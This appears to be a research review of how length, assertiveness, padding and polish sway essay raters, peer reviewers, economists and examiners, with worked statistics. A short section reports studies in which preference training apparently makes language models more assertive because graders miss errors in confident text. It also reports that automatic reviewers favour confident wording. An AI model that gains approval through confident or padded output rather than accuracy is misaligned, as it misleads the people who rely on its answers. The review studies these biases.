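The professors rated the simplified versions about 0.8 points lower on average. Armstrong called this modest support for his hypothesis, but even that depends heavily on one passage. Without the Parkan and Warren passage, the gap is about 0.5. Armstrong also rewrote the passages himself, and cutting adjectives and adverbs can remove qualifications that a referee would want.

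The professors in Armstrong's study did not prefer the hardest prose, although his title suggests that unintelligible writing wins prestige. In both cases with three versions, the original scored highest. Making it harder lowered the rating slightly, as in Oppenheimer's first experiment. The only clear disagreement between the two studies is about simplification, which raised ratings of the sociology abstract's author but lowered ratings of the management papers.

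One explanation is that readers expect a certain level of difficulty and mark down writing that is harder or easier than that. Armstrong's simplified passages were much easier to read than even the easiest management journals, so they may no longer have read like research. Oppenheimer chose the abstract with the most long words from a set of 25, and his simplified version was still fairly hard, rated 4.9 out of 7 for difficulty. Shorter words may have brought it closer to what students expected of a dissertation.

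The results may also differ because the professors were experts and the students were novices. Oppenheimer suggests that experts would find their own field's jargon easier to read than novices do, and might take its absence as a sign that the author is an outsider. On that view, both groups were using reasonable cues. They also answered different questions, since the professors rated the research and the students rated the author's intelligence. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right. A better test would ask experts and novices the same question about the same passages.

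If readers' reactions depend on their expectations, the accountant should respond well to "capital allowances", the normal term for a kind of tax relief, and badly to "utilise" where "use" would do. Irrelevant technical material, like the neuroscience and the equation that impressed some readers in earlier experiments, is a separate problem because it adds claims as well as difficulty.

### Assertive answers from language models

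In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) instructed language models to write in more or less assertive and complex styles. They then compared the errors that crowdworkers marked in the output with their own more careful checks. The crowdworkers missed some factual errors overall, and they were less likely to notice them when the text was assertive. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training a model on human preferences makes its output disproportionately more assertive.

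That result resembles the one for advisers who competed to sell their advice, except that nobody needs to intend it. If graders miss more mistakes in assertive answers, those answers win more comparisons, and training on those comparisons makes the model more assertive. The strength of this effect among professional graders would depend on how many of the mistakes they catch. The crowdworkers were closer to lay judges than to domain experts, and they marked short texts from earlier models.

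In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) studied how confident people were in a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. People who read the model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence in each answer, people's estimates became more realistic, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

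## Do longer essays get higher marks because they are better?

Report B is more than twice as long as Report A, and the accountant may have taken the five extra pages as a sign of thoroughness. Researchers have studied length mainly in timed student essays. Longer essays usually get higher marks, either because better writers produce more or because raters reward length itself. Professional documents have much less evidence, but in one large experiment padding raised experts' ratings.

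### How closely marks follow length

*Wordiness* (Powers, 2005) reviewed studies of written test answers, mostly essays. According to *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), most of those studies found a correlation of 0.50 to 0.70 between length and mark, which means the two shared between a quarter and a half of their variance.

Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, in *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, analysed 2,820 essays from the first three sittings of the new SAT, an American college admissions test, in 2005. Students had 25 minutes to write, and two trained raters gave each essay a combined score out of 12. Length correlated with score at 0.62 and explained 39% of the variance in scores. On average, an essay 100 words longer than another scored about 1.3 points higher. There were many exceptions, including a 220-word essay that scored 11 and a 329-word essay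 that got full marks.

Essays may have earned higher marks for looking long as well as for having more words. Essays that ran on to a second page averaged 7.4, compared with 5.3 for the others. Word count explained most of this gap, but 0.7 points remained after the researchers adjusted for it. Students with large handwriting may therefore have had an advantage. However, the adjustment may have been incomplete, because it relied on word counts by temporary staff, and two people counting the same essay came within two words of each other only 77% of the time.

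Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had made a much stronger claim in 2005, telling a reporter that someone who graded SAT essays by length, without reading them, would be "right over 90 percent of the time". Kobrin and colleagues note that he had looked at only a limited number of essays that the test's makers used to train raters. Training essays are usually clear examples of each mark, so their marks may follow length more closely than those of ordinary essays. In the larger sample, predictions from length had a typical error of 1.36 points out of 12, or 0.68 on a single rater's six-point scale. If the errors follow a bell curve, length alone would predict the right mark on the six-point scale only about 54% of the time.

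The link is at least as strong in the TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students. Fleckenstein and colleagues report that in *Beyond Essay Length* (Chodorow and Burstein, 2004), the number of words and its square explained 53% of the variance in human raters' scores. Including the square allows each extra word to count for less as an essay gets longer. Chodorow and Burstein also found that an early version of e-rater, a program that scores essays automatically, predicted the raters' scores only a little better than length alone did.

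Lee, Gentile and Kantor (2008), in *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays*, found even higher correlations, of 0.89 and 0.90, on two topics with 465 essays each. One reason may be that ability and essay length varied widely, which makes a correlation higher. The researchers sorted test-takers with uneven scores into groups, and the average length ranged from 84 words in one group to 371 in another.

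The link between length and marks varies across newer data sets. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024), one human rater's scores correlated at 0.74 with essay length. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared human scores with those of a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on three public collections of essays.

| Collection | Writers | Human scores and length (r) | Model scores and length (r) |
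|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | US pupils in grades 6 to 10 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS | Learners of English, including undergraduates | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | Learners of English | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Kucia and colleagues conclude from the first row that the model avoided a human tendency to confuse length with quality, but the correlations alone don't support that. The human raters may have seen real merits in the longer essays that the model's scores didn't reflect, since those scores agreed only moderately with theirs.

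Raters of the ASAP 2.0 essays gave one overall score, while raters of the other two collections scored several qualities separately, but separate scoring does not reliably weaken the link between length and marks. Lee and colleagues had raters score six qualities of the TOEFL essays, and all six scores correlated with length, from 0.60 for mechanics (spelling and punctuation) to 0.88 for development of ideas. Length also explained much of the correlation between the scores. Development and organisation correlated at 0.84 on one topic, but at 0.39 after the researchers removed the effect of length.

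This agreement could be a halo effect, or the students who write most may be better at everything. Raters can sometimes judge different qualities separately. In a 2016 study of first-graders that Fleckenstein and colleagues cite, length correlated at 0.62 with overall quality but only 0.09 with correct grammar and spelling.

### A fair sign of quality, or a bias?

Some link between length and marks is inevitable, if only because a blank answer earns nothing. Kobrin and colleagues argue that students need some space to develop a point of view, which the SAT's raters take into account. Writing a lot in a short time also requires fluency, which some researchers count as part of writing ability. The case for counting it is stronger in a foreign language, where people who have to search for words have less attention left for their argument. Length would then be part of what the test is meant to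 measure, or at least a fair sign of it.

Alternatively, raters may give credit for words that add nothing. Length would then bias the marks, and students would learn to pad their essays. A simple correlation between length and marks cannot show which explanation is right.

Researchers can get closer to an answer by comparing students of equal ability. A partial correlation estimates how closely two measurements would go together if a third stayed the same. If L is length, S is score and A is ability, the partial correlation between length and score is

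(r_LS − r_LA × r_SA) / √[(1 − r_LA²)(1 − r_SA²)].

Suppose that length and score correlate at 0.6, length and ability at 0.6, and score and ability at 0.8. The partial correlation between length and score, holding ability constant, is then (0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8) / √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25. Length would explain about 6% of the variance in scores among students of equal ability, compared with 36% among all students. Most of the original correlation would come from abler students writing more and scoring higher.

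The remaining 0.25 could have causes other than bias. A student may have had more to say about that day's topic than an equally able classmate, and deserved the higher mark. The result also depends on how well researchers measure ability. Suppose length correlates with ability at 0.6, scores correlate with ability at 0.8, and length and scores are linked only through ability. Length and scores then correlate at 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the true partial correlation is zero. If the researchers' ability test correlates with real ability at only 0.8, the observed correlations with ability fall to 0.48 for length and 0.64 for scores. The calculated partial correlation is then 0.26, and unbiased raters would appear to reward length.

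### Comparing students of similar proficiency

Fleckenstein and colleagues tried this kind of comparison on 2,389 essays by eleventh-graders in Germany and Switzerland. The students had 30 minutes to write about whether a teacher's ability to relate to students matters more than knowledge of the subject. Their essays averaged 311 words. Trained raters at the Educational Testing Service, which runs the TOEFL, scored each one from 0 to 5. The researchers estimated each student's English proficiency from school grades, reading and listening tests, and the student's opinion of their own writing.

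More proficient students tended to write only somewhat longer essays (r = 0.36). An essay 82 words (one standard deviation) longer than average was expected to score 0.59 standard deviations higher. When the researchers controlled for proficiency, the difference fell to 0.41 standard deviations, or about 0.3 points on the 5-point scale. The proficiency measures therefore explained only part of the link between length and scores.

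Adding length to the model also raised the share of variance explained from 38% to 62%. That 24-point increase is larger than the coefficient of 0.41 would allow in an ordinary regression, where it could add at most 0.41², or about 17 points. The model re-estimated proficiency each time, which may explain the difference. Even an increase of 17 points would mean that length mattered a good deal.

Fleckenstein and colleagues said in advance that a weak link between length and proficiency, together with a strong link between length and score, would favour the bias explanation. They found roughly this pattern, but they acknowledge that their measure of proficiency was incomplete because it included no test of grammar or vocabulary and no sample of the students' writing in their first language. A student who reads English well may write it slowly, and a short essay could accurately reflect that.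 The study therefore leaves open whether the raters were biased.

### Trainee teachers who preferred shorter essays

The same researchers then ran an experiment with 84 trainee teachers at a university in northern Germany, none of whom had rated essays of this type before. They chose 45 essays from the first study so that length and the professional raters' score were unrelated, with five essays for each combination of three scores (2, 3 and 4) and three lengths. Each trainee rated nine essays, one from each combination, using the same scoring guide as the professionals. The table shows the average ratings.

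| Professional raters' score | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |
| All essays | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.70 |

The trainees rated shorter essays higher, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Most of the difference came from weak essays, where short ones scored 0.84 points more than long ones. The gap was only 0.19 points for the other two quality levels. The published effect size for length is d = 0.94, but the researchers derived it from their test statistic. Dividing the overall gap of 0.41 points by the standard deviation of the ratings gives an effect size of about 0.3.

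The experiment does not show that the trainees were biased against length, because it held the professional raters' scores constant, and those scores may themselves have favoured long essays. Suppose the professionals add half a point to long essays and take half a point off short ones. A long essay with a score of 2 then deserves 1.5, and a short essay with a score of 2 deserves 2.5. A trainee who ignored length would rate the short one a point higher.

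Fleckenstein and colleagues think it implausible that beginners are less biased than highly trained raters. They suggest instead that the professionals were, at least to a degree, using length as a reasonable guide to quality, and that the trainees undervalued it. But this treats the professionals' scores as the standard, which is the point in dispute, and training could have taught raters to value length too much.

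Neither explanation fits perfectly. A fixed bonus for length would have produced the same gap at every level of quality, but the gap was large for weak essays and small for the rest. The trainees may have reacted to mistakes instead. The researchers suggest that many teachers of English as a foreign language see writing as mainly a matter of avoiding errors, and a long, weak essay can contain more of them. Random error in the professional scores is an unlikely explanation, because it would probably have pushed the result the other way. Long essays rarely score 2, so one that does is more likely than a short one to have been scored too low by chance.

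The mix of essays might also have seemed strange to anyone used to real classes. The researchers chose from 195 essays with a score of 2, of which only 15 were long, and 350 with a score of 4, of which only 22 were short. The trainees were also still students, so practising teachers might grade differently. Fleckenstein and colleagues found only two earlier studies of length and teachers' overall judgments, and in both, longer texts got higher grades.

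### Experienced raters follow length slightly more

If raters do overvalue length, better training might help. The testing researcher Isaac Bejar suggested in 2011 that training essays at each score should vary in length, so that raters don't learn to associate length with score. Experience alone doesn't seem to help. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite two comparisons of experienced and novice raters, by Barkaoui in 2010 and Attali in 2016, in which the link between length and score was slightly stronger for the experienced group.

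Attali (2016), in *A Comparison of Newly-Trained and Experienced Raters on a Standardized Writing Assessment*, found that novices' scores followed essay length less closely than experienced raters' scores did. He recruited the novices through Mechanical Turk and trained them for about half an hour on 20 practice essays, showing them the correct score after each one. Of the 48 who tried, 18 were accurate enough to continue, and 14 of them scored 100 essays from a college-level test. The 16 experienced raters had been scoring such essays for at least nine months. The result surprised Attali, who had expected less qualified raters to use length as an easy substitute for judgment.

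Experienced raters may have followed length more closely than novices more because they applied the scoring guide consistently than because they were biased. The novices' scores correlated less well with the consensus of the experienced raters (a median of 0.77, against 0.88), so they probably contained more random error, which weakens a correlation with anything, including length. Attali's novices had also passed a test of agreement with experienced raters, so untrained people might behave differently.

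Length can also affect how accurately raters score an essay. Wolfe, Song and Jiao (2016), in *Features of difficult-to-score essays*, measured how easily raters could match experts' scores. Length and variety of vocabulary together explained 25% of the variance in how easy an essay was to score accurately.

None of these raters were judging as domain experts, since essays on general topics have no specialist content to check. When a student writes about whether failure is necessary for success, a rater can judge little besides how well the student writes and how fully they develop the idea. An accountant, by contrast, can say with some authority that two pages of tax history don't belong in a report.

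### When writers have more time

Essays written under strict time limits may exaggerate the importance of length. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman collected results from College Board reports, a 2010 study by Milo Beckman and his own tests of students. The share of variance in scores that length predicted fell steeply as students had more time.

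| Time to write | Variance shared by length and score | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% | 0.63–0.77 |
| 1 hour | about 20% | about 0.45 |
| 72 hours | 10% or less | 0.32 or less |

Perelman also cites a 1990 study of essays that first-year psychology students wrote without a time limit, in which length explained only 1.7% of the variance in marks, a correlation of about 0.13. He attributes the pattern to tests that give students a few minutes to write on an unfamiliar topic, which greatly favours those who can produce a lot of text quickly. He notes that managers don't email employees a proverb and ask for a well-organised response in 25 minutes.

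His comparison is weaker than the trend suggests, because the students, topics and scoring guides differed as well as the time allowed. The students who had 72 hours were probably a more selective group than those who took the SAT, and a narrower range of ability lowers correlations. The psychology essays also had a limit of 1,250 words, and if most students wrote nearly that many, length could hardly predict marks. An experiment that gave similar students the same topic and different amounts of time would be a better test.

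Perelman's main point is still plausible. In a short test, every extra sentence takes time, so a long essay is some evidence that its writer thinks and writes quickly. A consultant with two weeks has time to write either four pages or nine, and the shorter version may take more skill. Length is even weaker evidence of effort or ability when the writer is a language model, which can add five pages in moments.

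Professional readers also have different expectations. Academic and workplace assignments usually come with a length or a range, and Perelman says that longer papers within the range are, on the whole, no better than shorter ones. He describes business memos as normally one or two pages long. Fleckenstein and colleagues similarly note that people expect emails to be concise. If a client asked for four pages, a nine-page report would not follow the instructions and would take longer to read.

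### Padded peer reviews

These arguments suggest that professionals should be less impressed by length than people who rate student essays, but the best available test casts some doubt on this. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Specialists write reviews of the papers submitted to the conference, and the trial tested how the length of a review affects judgments of it.

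The experimenters took ten reviews, each of a different paper, and wrote longer versions, trying to add nothing useful. They repeated the summary in other sections, turned the headings into introductory sentences, wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions and copied in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

The evaluators were 458 volunteers who had served as reviewers or meta-reviewers (who oversee a group of reviews) for other papers at the conference. The experimenters matched them to papers close to their own research. Each evaluator received one paper and either the original or the padded version of one review of it, chosen at random. They did not know that the trial was about length. The padded reviews averaged 4.29 on a 7-point scale and the originals 3.73.

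The evaluators also rated four specific qualities on a 5-point scale. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen rating of a padded review is higher than a randomly chosen rating of the original, with ties split evenly. If padding had no effect, the chance would be 50%.

| Rating | Advantage of padded version | Chance of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (7-point scale) | 0.56 | 64% |
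| Covers all the required aspects | 0.83 | 71% |
| Gives constructive feedback | 0.37 | 60% |
| Supports its evaluations | 0.31 | 59% |
| Shows understanding of the paper | 0.25 | 57% |

An overall figure of 64% corresponds to a d of about 0.5. The effect was somewhat smaller for meta-reviewers than for ordinary reviewers (0.39 points against 0.58), but there were only 124 meta-reviewers, so the difference could be due to chance.

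The effect was largest for coverage, as we would expect if evaluators judged completeness partly by the amount of text. Some of the other gains may have come from a halo effect. Others are easier to defend, because a copied abstract gives a fuller summary of the paper, which a reader could take as evidence that the reviewer had understood it. Repeating a point may also have made it seem better supported, as in the illusory truth effect.

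This is stronger evidence of bias than any of the correlations with essay marks, because the experimenters changed almost nothing except the length. Kobrin and colleagues had recommended a similar experiment for essays, keeping the topic and examples the same and varying the length. The judges were also domain experts with the relevant paper in front of them, and they still rated crude padding as an improvement.

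The trial's results may not fully apply to professional grading. The evaluators were unpaid and knew that they were taking part in research and that nothing depended on their ratings. They had not reviewed the papers themselves, so they would have had to read a technical paper before they could check a review properly. Many may have been unwilling to do that and used length instead, much as users became more confident in a language model's answers when its explanations were longer. Professionals who have studied the client's case might do better.

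Each evaluator also saw only one version. A grader who sees a short and a long report side by side can notice that the long one repeats itself, but also that the short one contains less. Goldberg and colleagues did not test which matters more.

The padding also took little time to read, about two minutes at 250 words a minute. At the same speed, Report B's five extra pages, at 400 words a page, would take about eight minutes, or 80 minutes in total for a board of ten. A grader who reads the report once may hardly notice the extra time. But if the accountant has to decide which report would serve the client better, those minutes count against Report B unless the extra pages contain something the board needs.

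## Do specialists rate well-written work in their own field higher?

Economists give slightly higher ratings to economics papers after professional editors have improved the writing, and chemistry examiners may do the same for exam scripts in better English. The experiments behind these results are the most informative in which specialists judged whole documents from their own field. Other experiments mostly used abstracts or introductions. Like the machine-learning researchers who preferred padded reviews, the economists and examiners knew their subject well, but they spent only about four or five minutes on each document.

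### Thirty economists and thirty edited papers

*Writing matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2024) reports an experiment on 30 papers by economics PhD students at New Zealand universities. The students had worked on each paper for eight months on average, and no journal had accepted any of them. Four of the 22 students spoke English as a first language, so the writing in many of the papers could probably be improved.

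Two editors from a plain-language consultancy spent a total of six hours on each paper. They had no training in economics, so they were unlikely to change the technical content, and the students checked that the meaning was the same. One editor improved the structure, for example by rearranging the introduction, and the other then polished the words and sentences. Feld and colleagues gave them a guideline to use familiar words, cut unnecessary ones, remove needless hedging such as "I would argue", and make sure that the abstract included the research question, how the paper answered it and the main findings.

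Thirty economists with PhDs, who refereed about six papers a year on average, each judged ten papers, five original and five edited. The researchers matched papers to economists by broad field. No economist saw both versions of a paper or knew that any had been edited, and only six guessed afterwards that the research was about writing. The table shows how editing changed their judgments, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

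| Economists' judgment | Average for original papers | Change after editing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | – | +0.20 standard deviations | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| Chance of accepting it for a conference | 58.8% | +8.4 points | 3.2 to 13.7 |
| Chance of rejecting it from a good journal without review | 47.7% | −5.1 points | −11.7 to 1.5 |
| Chance of publication in a good journal | 33.1% | +4.1 points | 0.2 to 7.9 |
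| Quality of the writing | – | +0.20 standard deviations | −0.01 to 0.40 |

With a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, a randomly chosen rating of an edited paper is higher than one of an original paper about 56% of the time. The conference result, which looks more impressive, measures only what the economists said they would do, as a percentage on a slider. Feld and colleagues compare it with real decisions at the *Journal of Human Resources*, where having once been an editor's colleague raised an author's chance of getting past the editor by 3.7 percentage points.

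Feld and colleagues asked the economists to spend about eight minutes on each paper, but the median was 4.5, which left little time to look beyond the writing. At 250 words a minute, 4.5 minutes is enough for about 1,100 words, roughly an abstract and an introduction, the parts the editors worked on most. The experiment probably shows the effect of good writing at close to its strongest, because a reader with an hour would also reach the methods and tables, where the two versions must have been much more alike. Feld and colleagues point out, though, that conference committees and journal editors often decide in as little time as the economists took.

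Not all of the effect is bias. An editor who moves the main finding to the first page has improved the paper for anyone who needs to use it, and Feld and colleagues regard writing as part of a paper's quality. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of the two editors' work. If most of the gain came from the new structure, the result would be little evidence about whether smooth sentences impress economists.

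Eighteen writing experts, such as technical writers and copywriters, also rated the papers. They thought editing had improved the writing by 0.60 standard deviations, three times the improvement the economists saw. The economists may have paid less attention to the writing, whereas the writing experts knew the project was about it. Yet editing raised the economists' ratings of the research as much as their ratings of the writing. This could be a halo effect, or the editing could have helped them understand what the paper had achieved. Feld and colleagues did not test comprehension.

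Editing seemed to help badly written papers most. It raised the economists' ratings of them by 0.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 for well-written papers, but a gap of that size could easily be chance (p = .41). The gap was much larger among the writing experts (1.04 against 0.17), partly because the researchers used those experts' own ratings of the originals to decide which papers were badly written. A paper that was rated low partly through bad luck would tend to get a higher rating from new raters, even without editing.

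Two of the three authors worked for the consultancy that was paid NZ$7,500 to do the editing. They preregistered the experiment and published the data, which limits how much this could have affected the results. They found the opposite of what Armstrong found with management professors, but his experiment used far fewer texts.

### Chemistry examiners and scripts with equal marks

An experiment in England used a chemistry exam for 16-year-olds, with 39 short questions worth 60 marks. The experimenter chose 40 pupils' scripts and made a second version of each that changed one feature but kept the total mark the same. Colleagues copied out both versions by hand, so the handwriting was the same within each pair but differed between pairs. In ten pairs, one version had better spelling, grammar and punctuation in the longer answers. In another ten, one version had wrong answers where the other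 had blanks.

The judges were the six examiners who had helped set the grade boundaries for that exam. Each ranked 20 packs of four scripts from best to worst, without seeing any marks. They saw both versions of every script, but in different packs, and did not know there were two. They were instructed to take about 15 minutes per pack, or just under four minutes per script, and not to re-mark the answers.

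A ranking of four scripts contains six comparisons between pairs, and a statistical model turned these comparisons into a quality score for each script. The scores are in logits. If p is the chance that judges prefer one script to another, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = (quality of the one) − (quality of the other).

If 75 of 100 accountants prefer Report B to Report A, the odds in B's favor are 3 to 1, and B is ahead by ln 3, or about 1.1 logits. Two equally good reports are 0 logits apart, because each wins half the time. A lead of 1 logit gives a 73% chance of winning. Logits are convenient because they add up. If B is 1 logit ahead of A, and A is 1 logit ahead of a third report, B should be 2 logits ahead of the third report and beat it about 88% of the time.

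The examiners' scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the marks. The scripts ranged from 12 to 52 marks, which makes a high correlation easier to get, but the examiners still recognised quality without adding up marks. One logit was worth about 2.5 marks, so the effect of each change can be expressed in marks. The experimenter also varied which questions had earned the marks. The last column of the table gives the model's estimate of the chance that an examiner would prefer the changed version to its twin.

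| Difference between scripts with equal marks | Effect in logits (standard error) | Worth in marks | Chance of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better spelling, grammar and punctuation | 0.42 (0.27) | 1.1 | 60% |
| Wrong answers instead of blanks | 0.85 (0.29) | 2.1 | 70% |
| More marks from hard questions, fewer from easy ones | 0.54 (0.27) | 1.4 | 63% |
| More marks from "good chemistry" questions | 0.64 (0.28) | 1.6 | 65% |

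The effect of better English could be due to chance. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 2.4 marks, so the examiners may have ignored the English or treated it as worth slightly more than a two-mark answer. The experimenter had expected that it would not influence professional examiners. The effect also varied between scripts by more than chance would explain, and the largest differences all favoured better English.

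An effect this small could still change a close decision. Suppose one script is two marks better than another. That is a lead of 0.8 logits, so the stronger script should win 69% of comparisons. If the weaker script has better English, the lead falls to 0.38 logits and the stronger script wins only 59%. With a ten-mark lead, the difference in English would hardly matter.

Filling in blanks with wrong answers had a larger effect than improving the English, and examiners preferred the version with wrong answers in eight of the ten pairs. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, and the changes were not equally big. The experimenter changed only spelling, grammar and punctuation in one set of scripts, but replaced between about four and 13 whole answers in the other. The examiners' preference might also be reasonable, because a wrong answer can show that a pupil half understood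 a topic, even if the mark scheme gives nothing for it.

That excuse is weaker for professional work. In this exam a wrong answer and a blank both scored zero, but a wrong figure in a report can do more harm than a missing one. If Report A lists the vans' resale value as unknown, the client can ask a dealer, but if Report B gives a wrong value, the client may sign the lease because of it. A grader who likes completeness as the examiners did would favour B unless they noticed the mistake.

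After the rankings, the examiners wrote down what they thought had influenced them. All six said the "good chemistry" questions had, and five said good answers to hard questions outweighed poor answers to easy ones. The results supported both claims. But the examiners disagreed about blanks, which had the largest effect. Two said blanks gave a worse impression than wrong answers, and two suggested the opposite. Some said the quality of English should not count but might be hard to ignore, and that poor English can hide what a pupil knows. Experts may therefore be fairly reliable at identifying influences they approve of and less reliable at identifying others.

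### Experiments with abstracts and introductions

Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, tested whether scholars give lower ratings to research described in non-standard English. They took four real conference abstracts on language and communication disorders and had native Chinese speakers translate them into Chinese and back. They then edited the results to keep the science the same and understandable but the grammar clearly unusual. One version had "bilingual child" where the standard one had "bilingual children".

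The standard versions got higher ratings for scientific quality (p = .048), but the evidence is weak. Of the 102 people who began the survey, only 53 rated any abstracts. Because of a programming mistake, only two of the four abstracts appeared in both versions. One of the two got clearly higher ratings in standard English and the other did not. An analysis of just those two found no reliable difference (p = .21). Politzer-Ahles and colleagues call the results statistically inconclusive. They also did not check whether readers understood the non-standard versions as well as the standard ones.

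In an experiment, 125 surgeons showed only a mild preference among four styles of abstract. Each judged ten abstracts rewritten from published papers in a technical, scientific, promotional or dispassionate style. They were most likely to accept the technical version and least likely to accept the promotional one. Style accounted for 2.7% of the variance in their recommendations. An abstract in a style one standard deviation better than average had an estimated odds of acceptance about 1.35 times as high. If an average abstract had a 16% chance of full acceptance, the better style would raise that chance to about 20%.

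In a further experiment, reviewers preferred more cautious wording, the reverse of what the confidence heuristic predicts. In *What might get published in management and applied psychology?*, Bajwa, Langer and colleagues (2019) sent a 500-word introduction to reviewers for four leading journals. Half read a version with 17 hedges, such as "research has attempted to find a new way" instead of "research has found a new way". The 96 reviewers in the final sample gave recommendations from 1 (clear reject) to 5 (accept as is), averaging 2.82 for the hedged version and 2.48 for the plain one (d = 0.41).

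The reviewers did not notice the hedging. If anything, they thought the hedged version made less fuzzy claims than the plain one. Bajwa and colleagues conclude that reviewers have unconscious expectations about wording, probably learned from reading and reviewing in American academia. That is plausible because their earlier analysis of nearly 2,000 papers found that American management researchers hedge more than European and Indian ones. But the experiment used only one introduction, and a difference of this size in 96 people is close to what chance could produce. The sample also excludes people who read faster than 350 words a minute, who might have reacted differently.

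Hedging seems to have helped here, but the economics editors removed needless hedging, so neither adding nor cutting it can be a general rule. Management reviewers may see a cautious introduction as properly scientific, just as the professors in Armstrong's experiment seem to have expected academic writing to be somewhat difficult.

Language models that review papers react differently. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) rewrote 504 machine-learning papers in more and less confident language, trying to keep the science the same. Across the models they tested, the confident versions got better reviews. Whether the English was native-like had a much smaller effect, which varied by model. These results are a reason not to use automatic reviewers to estimate how much human specialists care about style.

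*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real work by letting specialists revise the text. For an imaginary conference, expert authors edited an abstract written by either a human or a language model. Other experts, who didn't know the source, then voted to accept or reject the result. The source made no difference to their votes, although the expert authors had tended to find the model's abstracts more readable. Abstracts with more edits were accepted more often, but the number of edits was not randomized, so authors who edited more may also have been more careful or more skilled.

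### Auditors reviewing other auditors' memos

Auditors routinely review memos in which junior colleagues explain a conclusion. The reviewer is a domain expert, reads the memo closely enough to take responsibility for it, and knows that its writer wants it to pass. This is much closer to the accountant's task than judging an abstract is.

In Tan and Yip-Ow's (2001) *Are Reviewers' Judgements Influenced by Memo Structure and Conclusions*, auditors reviewed a memo about whether a client's major customer would pay its debt. The writer had concluded that the customer either would or would not pay. Some memos presented the evidence neutrally, while others emphasized the evidence for the writer's conclusion and downplayed the rest. Later researchers on audit review cite the experiment as one in which reviewers gave less weight to the writer's conclusion under some conditions, but they say the evidence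 is mixed on whether reviewers can correct for slanted memos.

The form of a memo can affect judgments even when nobody is trying to slant it. *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos* (Agoglia, Kida and Hanno, 2003) used a case based on a real client that had suffered fraud. Auditors documented their assessment of the client's control environment in a memo that made the case for the conclusion (supporting), gave evidence on both sides (balanced) or went through the parts of the control system (component). The type of memo affected auditors' judgments.

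These experiments changed which evidence stood out, so they don't test the effect of polish. A reviewer who reads a one-sided memo has worse information than one who reads a balanced memo. The experiments are still relevant to professional grading because the two reports in a comparison will usually differ in emphasis as well as style. For example, if the heading "Leasing saves £4,000 a year" appears above a table that also shows the risks, the risks are easier to miss, whether or not the accountant cares about headings.

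### What records of real decisions add

Unlike surveys, records of real reviews cover decisions with real consequences, but they cannot show that the writing caused those decisions. Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* describes a study of nearly 80,000 reviews for one big computing conference, which found signs that reviewers were biased against authors from countries where fewer people speak English. Papers from those countries may also differ in topic, funding or access to equipment. Some reviewers told the researchers that they now treat a style typical of ChatGPT as a clue to where authors come from, so polished English may count against a paper.

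Politzer-Ahles and colleagues list 11 observational studies of whether academic publishing disadvantages people who write in a second language. By their own rough classification, four suggest it does, two suggest it does not, and five are unclear. Feld and colleagues cite similarly mixed studies of writing quality and citations. Better-written papers have more impact in some, the same impact in others, and less in others.

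*Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* (2021) compared social science papers before and after review, and found that reviewers criticised writing about as much as theory and method. This suggests that reviewers see judging the writing as part of their job, and so as partly relevant to the quality they are assessing. It doesn't show that poor writing lowered their opinion of the research.

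Court records and financial data have the same problem. If lawyers with more readable briefs won more cases, the reason might be that clients who can pay for good writers can also pay for good lawyers, or that strong cases are easier to explain simply. If analysts made better forecasts for companies with more readable annual reports, the companies might just have simpler businesses. Experimenters can avoid this problem by comparing versions of the same text, and Feld and colleagues note that others have done so with legal documents and financial reports. For a fair comparison with the economists, judges or analysts would have to rate how good the argument is, not how easy it is to follow.

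### Reading time and ease of checking

If experts rely on writing quality when they cannot check the content, writing quality should affect their judgments less when checking is easy or they have more time. The table compares the experiments on this point.

| Judges | What they read | Time for each document | Chance to check the content | Effect of the changed writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | Whole papers | 4.5 minutes (median) | Poor: the data and calculations take hours to check | 0.20 standard deviations |
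| Chemistry examiners | Exam scripts | Just under 4 minutes (suggested) | Good: they knew the right answers | 1.1 marks out of 60, possibly zero |
| Management reviewers | One introduction | At least 1.4 minutes | Very poor: it contained no results | 0.41 standard deviations |
| Scholars of communication disorders | Abstracts | Not reported | Very poor | Favoured standard English, but inconclusive |

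The pattern is roughly what this explanation predicts, but the table is weak evidence for it. The examiners' effect and the economists' effect are on different scales. Dividing the examiners' 0.42 logits by the standard deviation of quality among their scripts, about 4.5 logits, gives 0.09 standard deviations, less than half the economists' figure. But the experimenter deliberately chose scripts from across the mark range, which makes the standard deviation large and the effect look small. Among scripts of similar quality, 0.42 logits would be a much larger fraction of a standard deviation.

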